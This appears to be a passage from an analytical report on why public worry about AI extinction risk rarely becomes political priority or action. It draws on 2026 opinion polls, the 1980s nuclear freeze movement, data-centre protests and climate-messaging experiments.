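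The statement also encouraged people to talk about priorities by placing AI next to pandemics and nuclear war. Many respondents objected to that comparison but might still support rules on AI. Others brought up climate change, which the statement did not mention, and often argued that it was more urgent. Ranking climate change above AI doesn't show that worry about the climate had used up their capacity to worry about AI. Respondents younger than the median age were more likely than older ones to say that other priorities matter more (43.3% compared with 27.8%). However, the sample was not nationally representative, and Rethink Priorities warns that people may not know their real reasons.

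### Nuclear war in the 1980s

Nuclear war is the closest precedent for a threat of extinction that the public took seriously. Attitudes toward it showed a familiar gap between concern and salience. Howard Schuman, Jacob Ludwig and Jon Krosnick reported in *The Perceived Threat of Nuclear War, Salience, and Open Questions* (1986) that many Americans expressed serious concern when a question mentioned nuclear war, but few named it when asked for the country's most important problem.

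In *People's Reactions to Nuclear War* (1987), the psychologist Susan Fiske reviewed research showing that the typical American thought a nuclear war would be horrific but not very likely, and seldom worried about it. Most people supported a freeze on nuclear weapons by both superpowers, but most did nothing to bring it about. Robert Jay Lifton would have called this numbing, but low worry also makes sense for someone who thinks a war is improbable and sees no way to prevent one. Activists were different partly because they believed their efforts could have an effect.

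Most people did nothing, but the minority who acted built one of the largest protest movements in American history. In 1980 the arms control researcher Randall Forsberg proposed a freeze, under which the United States and the Soviet Union would stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Up to a million people demonstrated in New York in June 1982. That November, voters in eight of the nine states with a freeze proposal on the ballot approved it, and in May 1983 the House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution by 278 votes to 149.

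The nuclear freeze movement is strong evidence against the claim that people can't mobilise against a threat so closely associated with death. It is less clear whether its supporters were moved by the prospect of human extinction or by the threat to their own cities. Jonathan Schell's bestseller *The Fate of the Earth* (1982) argued that nuclear war could end humanity, but doctors who campaigned for disarmament often described what a single bomb would do to the city where they were speaking.

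The movement also had less influence on elections than on opinion. The freeze had majority support, mass demonstrations and a vote in Congress behind it, but it evidently did not decide how most people voted for president. In 1984 Ronald Reagan, who opposed the freeze, won 49 states against Walter Mondale, who supported it. The superpowers never adopted the freeze, although in 1987 they agreed to eliminate their intermediate-range missiles.

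On 20 November 1983, about 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* lists it among films that made an issue more salient and mobilised people, citing work by the psychologists Janet Schofield and Mark Pavelchak. But William Adams and colleagues polled Americans by telephone just before and after the broadcast and found almost no change in their views on defence policy.

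Several things may explain why the film did not change more minds. Many viewers already supported a freeze. Newspapers had discussed the film for weeks, and people who had read about it may have reacted before they saw it. Immediately after the film, the network interviewed Secretary of State George Shultz, who defended the government's policy. The film may have had more effect on Reagan, who saw it in advance and wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed." The film could not have started the freeze movement, whose largest demonstration and main votes had already taken place.

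*From Catastrophic to Concrete* argues that people should hear about present harms from AI rather than extinction, and the nuclear case is a problem for that view. The researchers reply that nuclear war was not abstract in 1983. People had seen pictures of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and millions still remembered the bombing of cities in the Second World War. AI has caused nothing comparable, so people have no such images of it.

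The reply is persuasive about Hiroshima but less so about personal memory. Most Americans alive in 1983 had been born after the war, and those who had lived through it at home had not seen their cities bombed. Both groups knew about the destruction from photographs, books and films. If those were enough to make nuclear war feel real, descriptions of an AI catastrophe might do the same. But they can't prove that an AI system could cause human extinction in the way that a photograph of Hiroshima proves that the weapon works.

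The movement had other advantages besides concreteness. People could see new missiles going into Europe and hear officials discuss how to fight a nuclear war. They knew which two governments controlled nearly all the warheads, and they could understand Forsberg's demand that both stop building them. If these advantages mattered more than images of Hiroshima, an AI campaign would depend less on making extinction vivid and more on finding a demand that people understand and believe would work.

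## Opinion polls on AI: concern, priority and support for rules

American opinion on AI in late 2026 looks much like opinion on the nuclear freeze in 1984. Most people say they are worried and most favour rules, but few put the issue first when they vote. The main exception is data centre construction, which has brought people out to protest.

### How worried people are

The Quinnipiac University Poll asked adults in late September how concerned they were that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival." 38% were very concerned, 35% somewhat concerned, 14% not so concerned and 11% not concerned at all. Roser takes this to mean that most Americans believe there is a risk. That is fair if "a risk" means any chance at all, but only 27% of registered voters in The Argument's poll called extinction from AI likely.

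People who worry about AI may be thinking of misuse by humans more than of a machine that escapes control. In a Quinnipiac poll, 52% said they worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% said they worried more about autonomous AI agents doing so. People in the first group might want limits on who can use a powerful system more than tests of how the system behaves by itself.

The pace of AI development also worries people. The Associated Press–NORC Center for Public Affairs Research (AP-NORC) interviewed 2,140 adults on 24–28 September and published the results in October. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% said AI was developing too quickly in the United States, 8% said too slowly, and about a quarter thought the pace was right.

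The five surveys that Roser compared are about AI in general, not extinction. In June, Pew asked 3,488 adults whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned or more excited, and 52% said more concerned while 9% said more excited. In March, Quinnipiac asked 1,397 adults whether AI would do more harm or more good in their own day-to-day lives, and 55% said more harm while 34% said more good. With no middle answer in the Quinnipiac poll, many more people gave a positive view than in Pew's. In October, Ipsos asked 2,545 adults about AI's effect on society, and 17% called it "extremely bad" while 2% called it "extremely good."

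Negative views of AI have grown since 2021, when Pew found about two concerned people for every excited one. The ratio is now more than five to one, although Pew's 2021 question referred to "artificial intelligence computer programs" and defined them first. Opinion has moved less during 2026. Quinnipiac's figure for "more harm than good" was 55% in March and 53% in September.

### Where AI ranks

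AI ranked well below the economy in polls before the November midterms. In the AP-NORC poll of 1,119 adults on 8–12 October, 35% named AI among the most important issues for their vote, compared with 85% for the economy, 69% for healthcare and 64% for the war with Iran, according to EconoTimes. In a Gallup poll of registered voters on 1–19 October, 47% said the war was extremely important to their vote for Congress, and 30% said the same of the construction of data centres.

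These percentages depend heavily on the answers offered. *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (Hartig, 2026) reports that 84% of registered voters told Pew the economy was "very important" to their vote. In another survey, apparently Gallup's, 50% called it "extremely important", according to *Key Issues Shaping American Voters’ Choices* (Khatib, 2026). Few people can have changed their minds about the economy between the two polls, so a similar gap between two figures for AI would mean little.

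Following one pollster over time is a safer way to tell whether AI has risen as a priority. *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical* (Boudreau, 2026) reports two surveys in which Navigator Research, a progressive polling project, asked Americans to name policy priorities for the president and Congress. The share naming AI rose from 7% in December 2025 to 16% in September 2026. The cost of living was still far ahead at 60%, followed by jobs and the economy at 44% and healthcare at 38%. A June 2025 survey in five countries for the Seismic Foundation also placed AI low, but it covered other publics and can't be used as an earlier point in the American trend.

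AI therefore gained priority in a year when voters also faced a war and, by Khatib's account, energy prices 20% higher than a year earlier. This fits poorly with a strict version of displacement. But people could evidently name several priorities, since the top three alone add up to 142%, so more people could choose AI without fewer choosing something else. The question didn't ask what about AI worried them, and some were probably thinking of jobs or electricity bills.

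The parties also offer worried voters little choice on AI. In AP-NORC's September poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% said neither could be trusted to do a good job. In July the Pew Research Center found that 51% agreed with neither party's policies on AI. Worried voters who see no difference between the parties may reasonably vote on other issues, so AI could rank low in election polls without any avoidance or displacement.

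### Support for rules, a slowdown or a ban

Many more people support rules for AI than see them as urgent. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74% said it was very important for the United States to establish guardrails for AI, and another 17% said somewhat important. Respondents favoured requiring companies to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development, by 86% to 9%. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* found that 65% of respondents, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans, thought the government had done too little to regulate AI.

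People also give safety a higher priority than the goals usually cited against rules. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll in which about eight in ten adults said keeping AI under human control should be an extremely or very important priority for the government. About half said the same of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer said so of competing with China.

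Far fewer people want development to stop. When Quinnipiac offered four options for what American AI companies should do, 47% chose slowing down and 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also concluded from its own September poll that Americans want to slow AI, not stop it. More people approve of a ban when a pollster offers no milder options. In the Sentience Institute's 2023 survey on artificial intelligence, morality and sentience (AIMS), about 63% of Americans supported banning AI smarter than humans. That question was about a different policy, so the format can explain only part of the difference.

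Poll respondents can approve of a rule without having to give anything up, whereas a *conjoint experiment* makes them choose between whole proposals whose features vary at random. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, ran one in December 2025 with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each proposal gave priority to either safety or innovation, put either governments or companies in charge, and worked either nationally or internationally. Participants chose between two proposals at a time for AI in the workplace, in policing and in war.

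Proposals that put safety first were 12 percentage points more likely to win than those that put innovation first (about 56% versus 44%). The gaps between government and company control, and between international and national rules, were only about a quarter as large. The 56% figure understates the preference for safety because it includes pairs in which both proposals had the same aim. If the aims varied independently and with equal chances, half of the pairs were like this, and safety proposals won about 62% of their contests against innovation proposals (0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 62% = 56%).

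A preference of 62 to 38 is clear but much narrower than the 86 to 9 in Quinnipiac's poll. The two questions differ in many ways, and the experiment pooled seven countries, but opposition to strict rules could well grow once a campaign tells voters what they would lose. The preference for safety appeared in every country, most strongly in the United Kingdom, Germany and the United States, though in China it was small enough to be due to chance (*p* = 0.072).

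### What predicts support

Lundgren and Tallberg also asked all respondents how far they agreed, on a scale from 1 to 7, that AI requires regulation. Agreement was higher among people who saw AI as a high risk, people who knew more about AI, and people who were older, richer or better educated. Trust in technology companies, trust in government and position on the left–right scale made no significant difference.

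Many Americans want rules for AI even though they distrust the government, which would usually have to enforce them. A Pew study found that 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI and 59% had little or no confidence in companies to develop it responsibly, according to University of Georgia's *Pew Study Finds Americans Fear AI’s Societal Impact*. If 67% of adults doubt the government and 86% support independent standards, at least 53% must do both (67 + 86 − 100). Distrust of companies can make people want a check on them, while distrust of government can make people doubt that the check will work, and many people distrust both. Some people who would reject a government inspector may also have supported the standards because Quinnipiac's question used the word "independent".

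In Germany, politics did seem to matter. Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025), in *Understanding support for AI regulation*, analysed June 2023 telephone interviews with 1,506 people using a Bayesian network, a model that maps which answers depend on which others. Support for legal requirements depended strongly on political alignment and on whether people thought the European Union's planned rules were too strict, too weak or about right. The second link is nearly circular, because someone who finds the planned rules too strict has almost said that they want fewer rules. The political link is harder to dismiss. The seven-country study may not have found it because "left" and "right" mean different things in Brazil, China and Germany, or because it asked people to place themselves on a scale rather than say how they would vote.

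In the United States, Democrats are more worried than Republicans, and the gap was larger in the September polls than in those from earlier in the year.

| Answer | Poll (2026) | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is advancing too quickly | YouGov, 29 May–1 June | 71% | 66% | 5 |
| More concerned than excited about AI | Pew, 22–28 June | 56% | 49% | 7 |
| The risks of AI are very serious | YouGov, 18–21 September | 53% | 29% | 24 |
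| AI is developing too quickly | AP-NORC, 24–28 September | 76% | 54% | 22 |

The figures come from YouGov (2026), Roser, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) and Labow. The questions and pollsters differ, so the table is only weak evidence that the parties are moving apart. One plausible cause is that President Trump's supporters are following him, as climate opinion after 2008 seems to have followed politicians. Trump has opposed slowing AI down on the grounds that China would gain an advantage.

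Democrats and Republicans still agree on some goals. Similar shares of both parties told AP-NORC that the government should give high priority to keeping AI under human control and to protecting workers. They disagreed about how much priority to give environmental harm and competition with other countries. If the partisan gap in worry about AI keeps growing, agreement on safety rules could weaken too, as it did on climate policy.

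### Are the most frightened people less supportive?

Some versions of the avoidance account predict that fear commonly makes people deny the danger or dismiss the warning. If that were true, support for rules should fall as fear rises.

In Quinnipiac's poll, 73% of adults were concerned about human survival, and 14% did not support independent standards, counting those with no opinion. So at most 14% of adults were concerned but did not support the standards. Even in that extreme case, 81% of concerned people would support them. But we can't tell from these totals whether concerned people support the standards more than others do, because in the same case all unconcerned people would support them.

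Lundgren and Tallberg found the opposite of what this version of avoidance predicts. People who saw AI as a high risk were more supportive of regulation than those who saw it as a low risk. When choosing between proposals, people also preferred safety over innovation more strongly if they thought AI risky, found its consequences unpredictable, or expected it to affect them personally. If personal danger made people defensive, those who expected to be affected personally should have been the most likely to avoid the issue.

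These are correlations, and people who want regulation may rate the risk highly to justify it. The questions were also about AI in general, so people might react differently to the risk of extinction. Ortutay and Sanders report that Americans under 30 are more concerned about AI than those over 60, but in the seven countries support for regulation rose with age.

A more serious limitation is that surveys could miss the effects of avoidance. If some people find the danger so frightening that they play it down and tell a pollster the risk is low, the survey will count them among the unworried, who are less supportive of rules. The results will then look as if fear simply raises support. People who avoid the subject should also know less about AI, and people who knew less were less supportive, but boredom would produce the same pattern.

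The polls are thus good evidence against the idea that people who admit to being afraid reject safety rules. They are much weaker evidence on whether fear keeps people from thinking about AI or doing anything about it. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his chief worry was losing his job, then brought up the killer robots of *The Terminator*. He added, "I really don’t have anything I can do to control it." He was willing to talk about the danger but seemed to lack a sense that he could affect it.

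### Data centres

People have found a way to act on their concerns about data centres, the large buildings full of computers that run AI systems. Three pollsters recorded rising opposition to building one nearby.

| Pollster | Earlier | Later | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigator | 32% (December 2025) | 58% (September 2026) | +26 |
| Annenberg | 49% (February–March 2026) | 61% (later in 2026) | +12 |
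| Quinnipiac | 65% (March 2026) | 72% (September 2026) | +7 |

The share strongly opposed to a local data centre rose from 17% to 36% in Navigator's surveys. Majorities of Democrats (63%), independents (56%) and Republicans (53%) were against one. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* describes protests in dozens of states, and New York and Texas have paused permits for large data centres.

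This opposition is mainly about electricity and water, not fear of AI. Annenberg found that broader views of AI stayed stable while opposition to data centres rose, although Navigator found that AI had also become less popular. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 72% of opponents cited electricity costs and 64% cited water use, according to Texas Scorecard's *Poll Finds Americans Are Increasingly Opposed to Data Center Construction*. Navigator's respondents gave the same two concerns most often, followed by a less reliable electricity supply (29%) and projects approved in secret or without enough say for residents (24%).

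Suppose a company wants to build a data centre two miles from Maria's home. She already worries about her bills, and her neighbours say the project will raise them. Five county commissioners will vote on it at a hearing on Tuesday. She knows what she wants from them, and if enough people turn up she may get it. She also fears extinction, but that danger has no set place or date. She doesn't know what to ask for or which official could remove the danger, and she has no way of telling whether a law has worked.

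Several theories would have predicted the difference. The harm is close and concrete, as theories of psychological distance require. Residents believe they can act successfully, as Witte's model requires. People who deliberately put the rent first can oppose the data centre without changing their priorities, because opposing it is a way to protect their household budget. A higher electricity bill also doesn't remind anyone of death, so they have little to avoid. Because these conditions occur together, we can't tell from this case which matters most. Researchers could test the role of efficacy by comparing towns where residents can vote on a project with towns where a state agency decides. If efficacy matters, more people should mobilise in the first group even when the expected bills are the same.

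Tamilla Triantoro, who worked on the Quinnipiac poll, said that AI "faces a public acceptance test when it acquires a physical address." A company can satisfy people protesting against a data centre by paying for its own power plant or building somewhere else, but neither would make its AI systems safer. Campaigners for AI safety may still be tempted to join these protests, since fewer data centres could slow AI development.

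### Who decides when few people vote on an issue

A politician who ignores a popular measure loses little if its supporters vote on other issues. Companies the measure would affect have far more at stake, and they can follow every amendment, hire lobbyists and pay for campaigns. The benefits of an AI safety rule are spread over everyone, while its costs fall on a few firms, which makes it easier for those firms to organise.

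Congressional staff do not seem to expect voters to punish inaction on AI. In spring 2026, Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked senior staffers which three issues would matter most to voters in the midterms. AI or data centres were included by 6%, compared with 93% for inflation and the cost of living. They may have underestimated a growing concern, but their beliefs about voters affect which bills they spend time on.

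Organised political spending is a greater danger to safety rules than hostile voters are. With 86% in favour of independent standards and 9% against, opponents would have to be nearly ten times as likely as supporters to vote on the issue before backing the standards lost a politician more votes than it gained. In August 2025 technology investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million, to support candidates who favour light regulation of AI. Such spending does not prove that an industry will get the policies it wants.

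Research on other issues gives some support to the general argument. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), the political scientist Pepper Culpepper studied rules on corporate takeovers in Europe and Japan and found that business leaders usually prevailed when the public paid little attention. In a 2014 article, Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared 1,779 proposed American policies with the views of average citizens, affluent citizens and interest groups. After accounting for the other two groups, they found that the views of average citizens had almost no influence. But average and affluent citizens mostly wanted the same things, so average citizens often got what they wanted anyway, and their separate influence is hard to estimate.

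AI safety may be one of the issues on which the two groups differ. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people with high incomes, high education and professional or managerial jobs had a weaker preference for safety over innovation than others did. They also preferred government control to company control more strongly than others did, so they were not simply on the companies' side.

Organised interests can also lose, or oppose one another. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill, although parts of the technology industry had lobbied for the ban. Few voters were probably following the matter, and much of the resistance came from state officials and child-safety groups, which had their own reasons to organise. The industry can also lose when an issue becomes important enough to ordinary residents that politicians have to respond,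 as happened with the permit pauses in New York and Texas.

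## Experiments on climate messages

Researchers have tested more ways of talking about climate change than about any other slow, abstract threat. Large experiments only partly support each of two common pieces of advice to campaigners: to avoid frightening people and to make the danger feel near.

### Does frightening people backfire?

Most research on fear appeals, which try to persuade people by arousing fear of a threat, is about health. In 2015 Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues pooled 248 samples with more than 27,000 people. On average, fear appeals moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the intended direction by *d* = 0.29. The effect was 0.43 when the message also told people that the recommended action worked or that they could carry it out, and 0.21 when it didn't.

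These results only partly fit Witte's model, in which fear without efficacy backfires. Frightening messages worked better when they mentioned efficacy, but those that didn't still had a small positive effect, and Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired. However, the two kinds of message were tested in different studies, so those that mentioned efficacy may also have been better in other ways.

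Researchers have disputed fear appeals for decades, and *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* notes that even health organisations disagree about using them. In 2013 three critics, Gjalt-Jorn Peters, Robert Ruiter and Gerjo Kok, pooled only experiments that had varied both threat and efficacy and then measured behaviour. Greater threat changed what people did only when efficacy was high (*d* = 0.31). This tests Witte's model more directly, but few studies qualified. Researchers still rarely measure behaviour. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found that fear appeals generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one study recorded whether people got vaccinated, and in that study adding a fear appeal to a flipchart about tetanus made no difference.

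Saffron O'Neill and Sophie Nicholson-Cole published an influential warning against using fear in climate messages in 2009. They interviewed people in England and showed them pictures of climate change. Dramatic images caught people's attention and made the problem seem important, but often left them feeling that they could do nothing about it. They did not compare participants' later behaviour with a control group's, so the study can't show that frightening images reduce action.

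In *Apocalypse Soon* (2011), Feinberg and Willer proposed a reason why fear might backfire. Many people believe that the world is fair, orderly and stable. Climate change threatens this belief because it will harm children who did nothing to cause it. People can protect the belief by deciding that climate change isn't real, which would be denial rather than avoidance.

Feinberg and Willer tested the idea in two small experiments. The first, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Dire Messages About Global Warming Can Backfire, Study Shows*, involved 97 Berkeley students. Those who believed strongly in a just world became more sceptical about global warming after reading an article with an apocalyptic ending, and less sceptical if the article ended with possible solutions. In the second, according to Scientific American's *Why dire climate warnings boost skepticism*, 45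 people unscrambled sentences that described the world as fair for half of them and unfair for the rest. They then watched frightening videos about global warming. Those given the fair-world sentences were more sceptical afterwards than the others, and less willing to reduce their own emissions.

With about 22 people per group, the second experiment could reliably detect only an effect of about *d* = 0.85 or more, far larger than the effect of most messages. Feinberg and Willer later acknowledged the problem. Willer, Abeles and colleagues (2021), in *The Effects of Dire and Solvable Messages on Belief in Climate Change*, called the original studies underpowered and proposed repeating them with 6,860 people, about 48 times as many.

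### Making climate change feel near

Theories of psychological distance imply that campaigners should talk about local floods and heat waves. UNSW's *Most people already think climate change is 'here and now'* (2023) describes the usual complaint about polar bear pictures, which is that they show most people an animal they have probably never encountered in a place far from home.

However, *The psychological distance of climate change is overestimated* (van Valkengoed, Steg and Perlaviciute, 2023) reviews opinion polls showing that most people already think climate change is happening now and close by. It also finds that people who see climate change as more distant don't necessarily do less about it, and that attempts to make it feel nearer don't reliably increase action. A sizeable minority does see it as remote. In surveys cited in *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate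 change* (Sinclair, Cosme and colleagues, 2025), about 40% of Americans reported little or no impact on their community and expected little in the next 30 years. But if most people already see the threat as near, distance can't be the main reason they give it low priority.

Van Valkengoed told the magazine Grist that the myth that most people see climate change as a distant problem could do harm, because it may lead people to underestimate how much others care. Someone who thinks their neighbours are indifferent may not organise, and politicians may hesitate to pass laws.

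### Eleven messages in 63 countries

Most studies test one or two messages on one outcome, so their results are hard to compare. A *megastudy* tests many messages at once and measures the same outcomes for all of them. Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, ran one with 59,440 people in 63 countries. They asked other researchers to propose messages and writing exercises, then selected 11. They randomly assigned each participant to one of these or to a control group that read a passage from Dickens's *Great Expectations*. Each group had roughly 5,000 people.

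Three of the exercises correspond closely to theories of why people set distant threats aside:

- *Negative emotion.* Participants read a bleak account of climate change, with pictures. It told those who worried mainly about polar bears and rising seas that they were "barely scratching the surface of what terrors are possible".
- *Reduced distance.* Participants read about two recent disasters in their own region, chose which parts of their lives climate change affected, and learned that the right answer was all of them. They then described what it would do to them, their family and their community, imagining that it was happening today.
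- *Letter to a future generation.* Participants thought of a child under five and imagined that child as an adult in about 2055. They wrote the future adult a letter about what they had done, and still wanted to do, to leave behind a habitable planet.

Participants then rated, from 0 to 100, the accuracy of four statements about climate change, such as that it "poses a serious threat to humanity", and their support for nine policies. The researchers asked those who used social media whether they would share a tip about eating less meat and dairy. Finally, everyone could do a tedious task in which they searched pages of 60 numbers for those with an even first digit and an odd second digit. The researchers paid for a real tree for each page completed, up to eight.

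| Exercise | Belief | Policy support | Willingness to share | Trees planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced distance | +2.3 points, the largest gain | Smaller gain | Smaller gain | Fewer |
| Letter to a future generation | Smaller gain or none | +2.6 points, the largest gain | Smaller gain | Fewer |
| Negative emotion | Smaller gain or none | Smaller gain or none | +12.1%, the largest gain | Fewer |

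A different exercise had the largest effect on each of the first three outcomes, and none of the 11 increased tree planting. A campaign that judged messages by how often people shared them would therefore choose the frightening one, even though the letter raised policy support more. Willingness to share is also a weak measure of engagement, because participants agreed to share a tip about food rather than a warning.

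The gains in belief and policy support look small partly because there was little room for improvement. Average belief was about 86 out of 100, so the gain of 2.3 points closed about a sixth of the remaining gap. Policy support averaged about 72, and the gain of 2.6 points closed less than a tenth of its gap. The main analysis also combined popular measures, such as protecting forests, with less popular ones, such as taxes on meat and dairy, so the overall gain doesn't show that the letter persuaded people to accept costly policies.

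The result for reduced distance supports the theory less strongly than it seems to. Participants in that group also read that humans were without doubt the main cause of climate change, and one of the four belief statements was that human activities are causing it. Some of the gain may therefore come from learning that fact rather than from feeling that the danger is near.

Climate sceptics responded differently from people who accepted climate change. Reducing psychological distance strengthened belief even among sceptics, but most exercises did little to raise their support for policy. The letter was the main exception, raising support at nearly every level of belief. The bleak text lowered policy support among people with low to moderate belief but made even sceptics more willing to share the tip.

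This is better evidence of backfiring than Feinberg and Willer's two experiments, but it doesn't confirm their explanation. If frightened people protected their faith in a just world by denying climate change, their belief in it should have fallen, but the researchers report a backfire only for policy support. They also estimated participants' initial belief from answers given after the exercises, so the exact level of belief at which the bleak text began to backfire depends on their statistical model.

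Another exercise tried to correct the misperception that van Valkengoed described. Participants guessed how many people in their country considered climate change a global emergency, then learned the real figure. Learning it had no effect on belief, policy support or willingness to share. If people also stay silent about AI because they think nobody else is worried, publishing a poll may not be enough to get them to speak.

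### Why people planted fewer trees

The bleak text, the reduced-distance exercise, the letter and an appeal to work together all lowered the number of trees people planted. In an essay on the website Resilience, members of the research team linked the bleak text's effect to fatalism, in which people "post catastrophic memes for clicks" but do nothing useful. That explanation would fit Witte's model.

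Tiredness is a simpler explanation. The exercises that reduced planting also took the longest, and the letter is unlikely to have made people fatalistic. The control group had to spend only ten seconds on the Dickens passage, so its members had more time and patience left for searching through numbers. When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for time spent, five of the other exercises appeared to increase planting, although some of the negative effects remained.

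This adjustment isn't conclusive, because people partly choose how long to spend. Someone who writes a long letter is probably more conscientious than someone who writes two lines, and might have planted more trees anyway. A better solution is to give the control group an equally long task, which a later American study did.

The researchers also asked academics and members of the public to predict the American results. Academics predicted the effects on belief and policy support better than the public did, but on tree planting, neither group beat simple rules such as assuming no message would have any effect. Expert opinion is therefore a poor substitute for testing which messages make people act.

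### Later tests in the United States

Sinclair and colleagues tested 17 exercises on 7,624 Americans, who then said whether they intended to do more or less of 12 things, such as driving, donating and volunteering. The most effective exercise asked people to imagine themselves living through a bad future that the world had failed to prevent. Writing a letter to a future generation was the second most effective, by a small margin. Imagining a good future that climate action had made possible did not significantly increase people's intentions to act.

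The depiction of a bad future made people more afraid and angrier, and made them see more risk, so fear evidently didn't deter them. It didn't strengthen their belief that the actions would help. Facts about how much each action would reduce emissions did strengthen that belief, but didn't change intentions. Both findings fit poorly with a theory that treats efficacy as essential. However, the researchers had chosen actions feasible for ordinary people, so many participants may already have felt able to help.

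None of the exercises about the future made climate change feel less distant, not even the two that raised intentions most. This supports the conclusion of van Valkengoed and colleagues that reducing distance isn't necessary. But it is easy to state an intention, and the control group did no exercise before answering the questions, so some participants may have given the answers they thought the exercise called for.

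*A megastudy of behavioral interventions to catalyze public, political, and financial climate advocacy* (Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues, 2026) measured some real actions. The researchers tested 17 exercises on 31,324 Americans, while the control group watched a five-minute video about tying knots. Participants could write to their representative, in letters that the researchers delivered, and donate money that the researchers provided. Other outcomes were promises to act, such as by attending a march.

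The most consistently effective exercise described successful campaigns and told people that taking part would make them happier and more connected to others. It increased public advocacy, such as joining groups and promising to attend marches, by 10 percentage points (*d* = 0.30), and political advocacy by 6 points (*d* = 0.16). Follow-up studies suggested that the message about success and the promise of good feelings both contributed. An exercise that combined threat, injustice and efficacy was less effective.

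The exercise that combined efficacy with hope therefore did better than the one that combined efficacy with fear, but the two differed in more than emotion. The hopeful one credited a real organisation, the Sunrise Movement, with helping to pass a climate law. The threatening one asked people whether action would make the world fairer. To isolate the effect of fear, researchers would have to use the same success story with and without a frightening introduction.

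Different messages again worked best for different outcomes. An appeal to keep America's natural wonders pure increased donations most, while a patriotic appeal to protect the American way of life increased letters to representatives most. The patriotic appeal raised the odds of writing by 27%, which would take the share who wrote from 41% in the control group to about 47%. The letter to a future generation, which had increased policy support most in the 63-country study, did not significantly increase political advocacy. Getting people to approve of a policy and getting them to press a politician to adopt it apparently require different messages.

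In this experiment, the control task was about as long as the letter exercise, and the exercise increased financial advocacy instead of reducing action. Tiredness is therefore a more likely explanation for the lower number of trees, although donating someone else's money takes much less effort than searching through numbers.

Most messages had limited effects on Republicans, but the appeal to purity raised their financial advocacy by 7 points. Messages about jobs, better health and other side benefits of climate policy did not increase any kind of advocacy, nor did an appeal to Americans' collective responsibility for past emissions.

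Two weeks later, the researchers found no differences between the groups. Only a quarter of participants answered the follow-up survey, and Goldwert and colleagues say this sample was too small to detect lasting effects. But with about 450 people per group, it should usually have been large enough to detect the largest original effect, *d* = 0.30, if that effect had lasted in full. The effect probably shrank, although perhaps half of it could have remained and gone undetected. Respondents were also about nine years younger on average than the original sample, so they may not represent the other participants.

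### What could carry over to AI

The finding most likely to apply to AI is that sharing, policy support and action respond to different messages. It appeared in the global study and both American ones, which used different exercises and measured different outcomes, and it does not seem specific to climate. A frightening video about AI may therefore spread widely but do little to increase support for safety rules. The effects of messages on opinion about AI may also fade within weeks unless people hear them again.

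The effect of reduced distance is less likely to transfer to AI risk, because it relied on visible damage. American participants read about a record heat wave and two hurricanes. AI has caused harm too, but no disaster that resembles human extinction, so a message about nearby harm would have to describe fraud or chatbots linked to suicides. Such a message might make those harms feel closer without making extinction more believable.

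Climate change and AI risk also differ in scientific agreement. In one exercise in the global study, participants were told that 99% of climate scientists agree that the planet is warming, mainly because of human activity. Nobody could truthfully make such a claim about extinction from AI. A campaign could say that many experts take the risk seriously, but a message that the median machine learning researcher puts the risk at 5% might have a very different effect from one about near-certainty.

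The backfire among climate sceptics could be a greater problem for AI campaigns, because most American voters don't say that extinction from AI is likely. A bleak message about AI would therefore reach far more doubters than one about climate change. But these doubters may have thought little about the issue, and could be easier to persuade than climate sceptics, many of whom have held their view for years and share it with their political party.

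Party positions are also less fixed on AI than on climate. Even among Republicans, a majority thinks AI is developing too quickly, so they may resist a message about AI safety less than one about emissions. But the gap between the parties seems to be growing, so results from 2026 may not hold for long.

After decades of warnings about climate change, there is little room to strengthen people's belief in it, and they may hardly notice another warning. A first serious explanation of AI risk could change more minds, but its effects could also fade sooner, since people have fewer settled opinions to connect it to and may soon hear a convincing argument against it.

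The most effective American exercise relied on success stories. Climate campaigners can point to laws they helped pass and to the recovery of the ozone layer, which the global study used as an example of people solving a worldwide problem. AI safety campaigners have fewer victories. They could borrow examples from arms control, but these would work only if people believed that AI can be controlled in a similar way.

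The letter to a future generation does not depend on visible damage or scientific consensus, so it is the easiest exercise to adapt. But participants have to describe what they have done about the problem. Someone worried about the climate can mention taking the train or eating less meat, while Maria, who worries about AI but has never acted on it, would have nothing to put in the letter. She would also be writing to an adult in 2055, which assumes that humanity will survive until then.

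## Experiments on messages about AI risk

Experiments on messages about AI risk make different comparisons, so their results can seem to conflict. When people choose between messages, those about extinction come last. But people who read a warning of an AI catastrophe become more worried and more supportive of rules than people who read nothing.

### Three reasons extinction messages might fail

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* gives three psychological reasons why warnings of extinction have not mobilised the public. The first, that people avoid reminders of death, is the weakest because it relies on terror management theory, whose main effect has mostly failed to replicate in large studies.

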